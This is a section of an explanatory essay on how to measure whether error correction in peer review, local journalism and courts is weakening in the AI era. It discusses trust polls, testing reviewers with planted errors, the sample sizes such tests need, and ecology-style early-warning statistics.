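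AI has made both the refusal rate and the hours spent per review less useful for detecting damage to peer review. A reviewer who pastes manuscripts into a chatbot can accept every invitation and finish each review in ten minutes, so refusals would fall as checking got worse. Hours per review would also fall, but the same would happen if a good tool helped careful reviewers find the same errors faster.

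For journalism, the closest equivalent is the number of reporters per head. In 2025 the non-profit Rebuild Local News and the software company Muck Rack estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 8.2 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. Most of that fall came before AI search answers, so it doesn't measure AI's effect, but it does show how little reporting capacity was left when they arrived. A further fall would be a warning, though the count doesn't distinguish reporters who cover the courts from those who cover restaurants.

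The share of claims that somebody independently checks would be a better leading indicator than any of these, but it's rarely available. In 2012, Makel and colleagues estimated that about 1% of psychology papers since 1900 were replications. That figure is old and covers only one field. Anyone updating it would also have to decide whether checkers who consult the same AI model count as independent.

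### What trust polls measure

Trust is easier to measure, and pollsters ask about it every year. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup found a small rise in Americans' trust in the media in September 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found one in the same month. But the Reuters Institute's June report, summarised in ECO's *Confiança nas notícias a nível global atinge nível mais baixo* (2026), found a fall in trust in news worldwide. The latest figures on trust in scientists come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) and from a Wellcome survey of more than 140,000 adults worldwide, described in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* (Gale).

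| Survey | What people said | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US | A great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media | 33% (2026) | 28% (2025) |
| Pew, US | At least some trust in national news organisations | 62% (2026) | 56% (2025) |
| Reuters Institute, US | Trust most news most of the time | 25% (2026) | 30% (2025) |
| Reuters Institute, 48 markets | Trust most news most of the time | 37% (2026) | 48% (2015) |
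| Pew, US | At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 77% (2026) | 87% (2020) |
| Wellcome, worldwide | At least some trust in science | 72% (2025) | 80% (2020) |

Between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of Americans trusted the news in 2026, depending on the question asked. Whether trust rose or fell also depends on the survey, although it may have recovered between the Reuters Institute's interviews and September.

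The rise in media trust that Gallup measured came mainly from Republicans. Their trust rose from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' trust fell from 51% to 50% (Fischer 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Better journalism is very unlikely to explain such a large rise in one year among Republicans alone. On the day it published this result, Gallup also reported that only 69% of Americans thought the media had a lot of freedom, a record low (Vigers 2026, *U.S. Media Freedom*).

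Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) notes that Gallup's figure for trust in the media was 68% in 1972. Most of the fall since then came long before chatbots. Confidence in scientists had dropped to about its present level by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Gale reports that the Wellcome survey doesn't establish a cause, though Wellcome's chief executive thinks the politicisation of science during the pandemic contributed.

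A poll would be more useful next to a measure of performance, which would show whether the trust was deserved.

| Indicator | Type | How it could improve while checking gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Time to retraction | Lagging | Journals retract easy cases quickly and ignore hard ones |
| Number of retractions | Ambiguous | Critics stop looking, so the number falls |
| Reviewer refusals | Leading, but weaker since chatbots | Reviewers accept more papers and let AI read them |
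| Hours per review | Ambiguous | Reviewers spend longer on wording and less on methods |
| Reporters per head | Leading | Publishers hire celebrity reporters and cut court reporters |
| Share of claims independently checked | Leading | More people check, but all use the same model |
| Trust in media or scientists | Ambiguous | A popular outlet stops checking its stories |

### Planting known errors

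Testers can measure how well peer review detects errors by inserting the errors themselves, so they don't need a working journal to find out which claims are false. If an editor inserts N errors into manuscripts and reviewers catch k of them, the detection rate is k/N. Schroter and colleagues did this in an experiment at the *BMJ*, but a monitoring programme would have to repeat the test every year with errors of similar difficulty.

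Small tests give vague answers. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.14,

or 46% to 74%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50% between two years, at the usual 5% significance level, the editor would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 384

planted errors each year. Noticing a fall of only five points would take about 1,530.

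Putting several errors in each manuscript saves effort, but a careless reviewer will tend to miss all of them, so they aren't fully independent tests. With four errors per manuscript and a correlation of 0.2 between the results for errors in the same manuscript, the number of errors needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 615 in 154 manuscripts. That many manuscripts would be less than 1% of the submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, but far too many for a small journal.

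The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many others remain. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and also find 300 real ones. If they're equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 300 / 0.60 = 500 real errors, and they missed about 200. Using the interval above, the number missed is between about 110 and 350. An editor who did this every year could tell whether a fall in corrections came from fewer errors or less checking.

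The weak point of testing with planted errors is the assumption that these errors are as hard to find as real ones. A wrong sample size is easy to plant, but a convincing set of invented patient records takes a lot of work. Testers also can't reuse errors they have published, because those errors might be in an AI reviewer's training data.

The test would also burden reviewers, who are volunteers. Reviewing 154 fake manuscripts, with three reviewers each and four hours per review, would waste about 1,850 hours of their time. With authors' permission, editors could instead insert errors into real submissions, judge the papers on the original versions, and tell the reviewers afterwards. Little of the reviewing would then be wasted.

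Reviewers could consent to the tests in general terms when they join a journal's pool. Some airport X-ray scanners already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. The staff know about the practice but not when to expect an image. Reviewers who knew about the tests might read more carefully, which would raise the measured rate. If this effect stayed about the same each year, a fall in the rate would still show.

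Someone also has to remove planted errors. Osmanovic Thunström's invented disease was in effect an unannounced test of the literature, and it ended up in a peer-reviewed journal. Courts can't take that risk, because someone could lose their home or liberty over a false citation planted in a live case. But a laboratory can run tests without affecting a real defendant's case. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, in Texas, began mixing mock evidence into its analysts' casework.

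Törnberg proposes measuring how well different rules work by giving manuscripts with known errors to populations of AI agents, which avoids wasting volunteers' time. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents with a public log of activities and decisions. The results wouldn't automatically carry over to human reviewers. But he also suggests treating every reform as an experiment, an idea he borrows from the psychologist Donald Campbell, and that applies to people too. For example, a publisher could introduce an AI checker at a randomly chosen half of its journals and compare detection rates between the halves.

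### Early-warning statistics from ecology

Ecologists have tried to predict failures without detailed knowledge of how a system works. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *Nature*, 2009) reviews the idea. A clear lake can absorb some fertiliser from nearby farms and then suddenly turn murky. As it approaches that tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances such as storms, so each measurement of the lake is more similar to the previous one.

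Let x be the lake's distance from its usual state. In the simplest model,

next month's x = f × this month's x + a random shock.

The autocorrelation, f, is the similarity between each value and the one before. A disturbance halves in a month when f is 0.5, but takes more than six months to halve when f is 0.9. When f is high, new shocks arrive before the lake has recovered from earlier ones, and their effects add up. The variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − f²), which is 1.33 for f = 0.5 and 5.26 for f = 0.9, so the variance becomes about four times as large even though the shocks haven't changed. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported an experiment in which they added predatory fish to a real lake and saw such signals more than a year before its food web finished changing.

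The statistic could, in principle, detect a weakening of error correction. In the earlier model of false belief, with a misleading rate i and a correction rate c, a fraction f = 1 − i − c of any disturbance remains after each month. Doubling the misleading rate or halving the correction rate raised false belief from 10% to 18%, so one survey wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases. But f would be 0.78 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Repeated surveys might therefore show that correction had weakened, even though this model has no tipping point.

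Measuring f precisely enough to detect damage would take many years. The standard error of an estimate of f from n measurements is roughly √((1 − f²)/n). With ten annual values and a true f of 0.5, the standard error is 0.27, so an estimate of 0.9 would not be surprising. Reliably distinguishing 0.78 from 0.89 would take about 200 monthly surveys, or nearly 17 years, and sampling error in the surveys would make it harder still.

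False alarms are another problem. Suppose analysts watch 100 institutions, two of which are close to failing. If the statistic flags 80% of failing institutions and 10% of healthy ones, it will flag on average 1.6 failing institutions and 9.8 healthy ones, so only about 14% of its alarms will be right. The variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to slow recovery. In Pew Research Center's series, trust in national news fell from 67% to 56% between March and September 2025, then rose to 62% a year later. Retraction counts jump whenever a publisher retracts a paper mill's articles in bulk.

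There's also no proof that journals or courts have tipping points. Some may get gradually worse, while others fail because someone decides to close them. Meta's decision to drop its American fact-checkers wouldn't have shown up as slower recovery beforehand. For now the method is better suited to research than to raising alarms, although recording how quickly institutions recover from errors would still be worthwhile.

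### What is monitored now

Monitoring in 2025 and 2026 mostly counts known failures (retraction databases, Charlotin's list of court cases) or the people who look for them (the annual surveys of fact-checkers). Retraction Watch reports that Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, now routinely identifies reviews that rely on retracted papers and has found scores of them. This tests whether corrections reach the people who use the evidence, which few other programmes attempt.

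As far as the public record shows, nobody regularly measures:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers at any large journal or conference catch;
- how often human and AI reviewers miss the same errors because they use the same model;
- how long doctors, officials or chatbots go on relying on a claim after its retraction;
- how many council meetings and court hearings take place without a reporter;
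- the share of all court filings that contain an invented citation, including those nobody noticed.

The last of these would probably be the easiest to start with. A research group could draw 1,000 American federal filings at random and look up every citation. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the filings are public, so the researchers wouldn't need to deceive anyone or plant anything.
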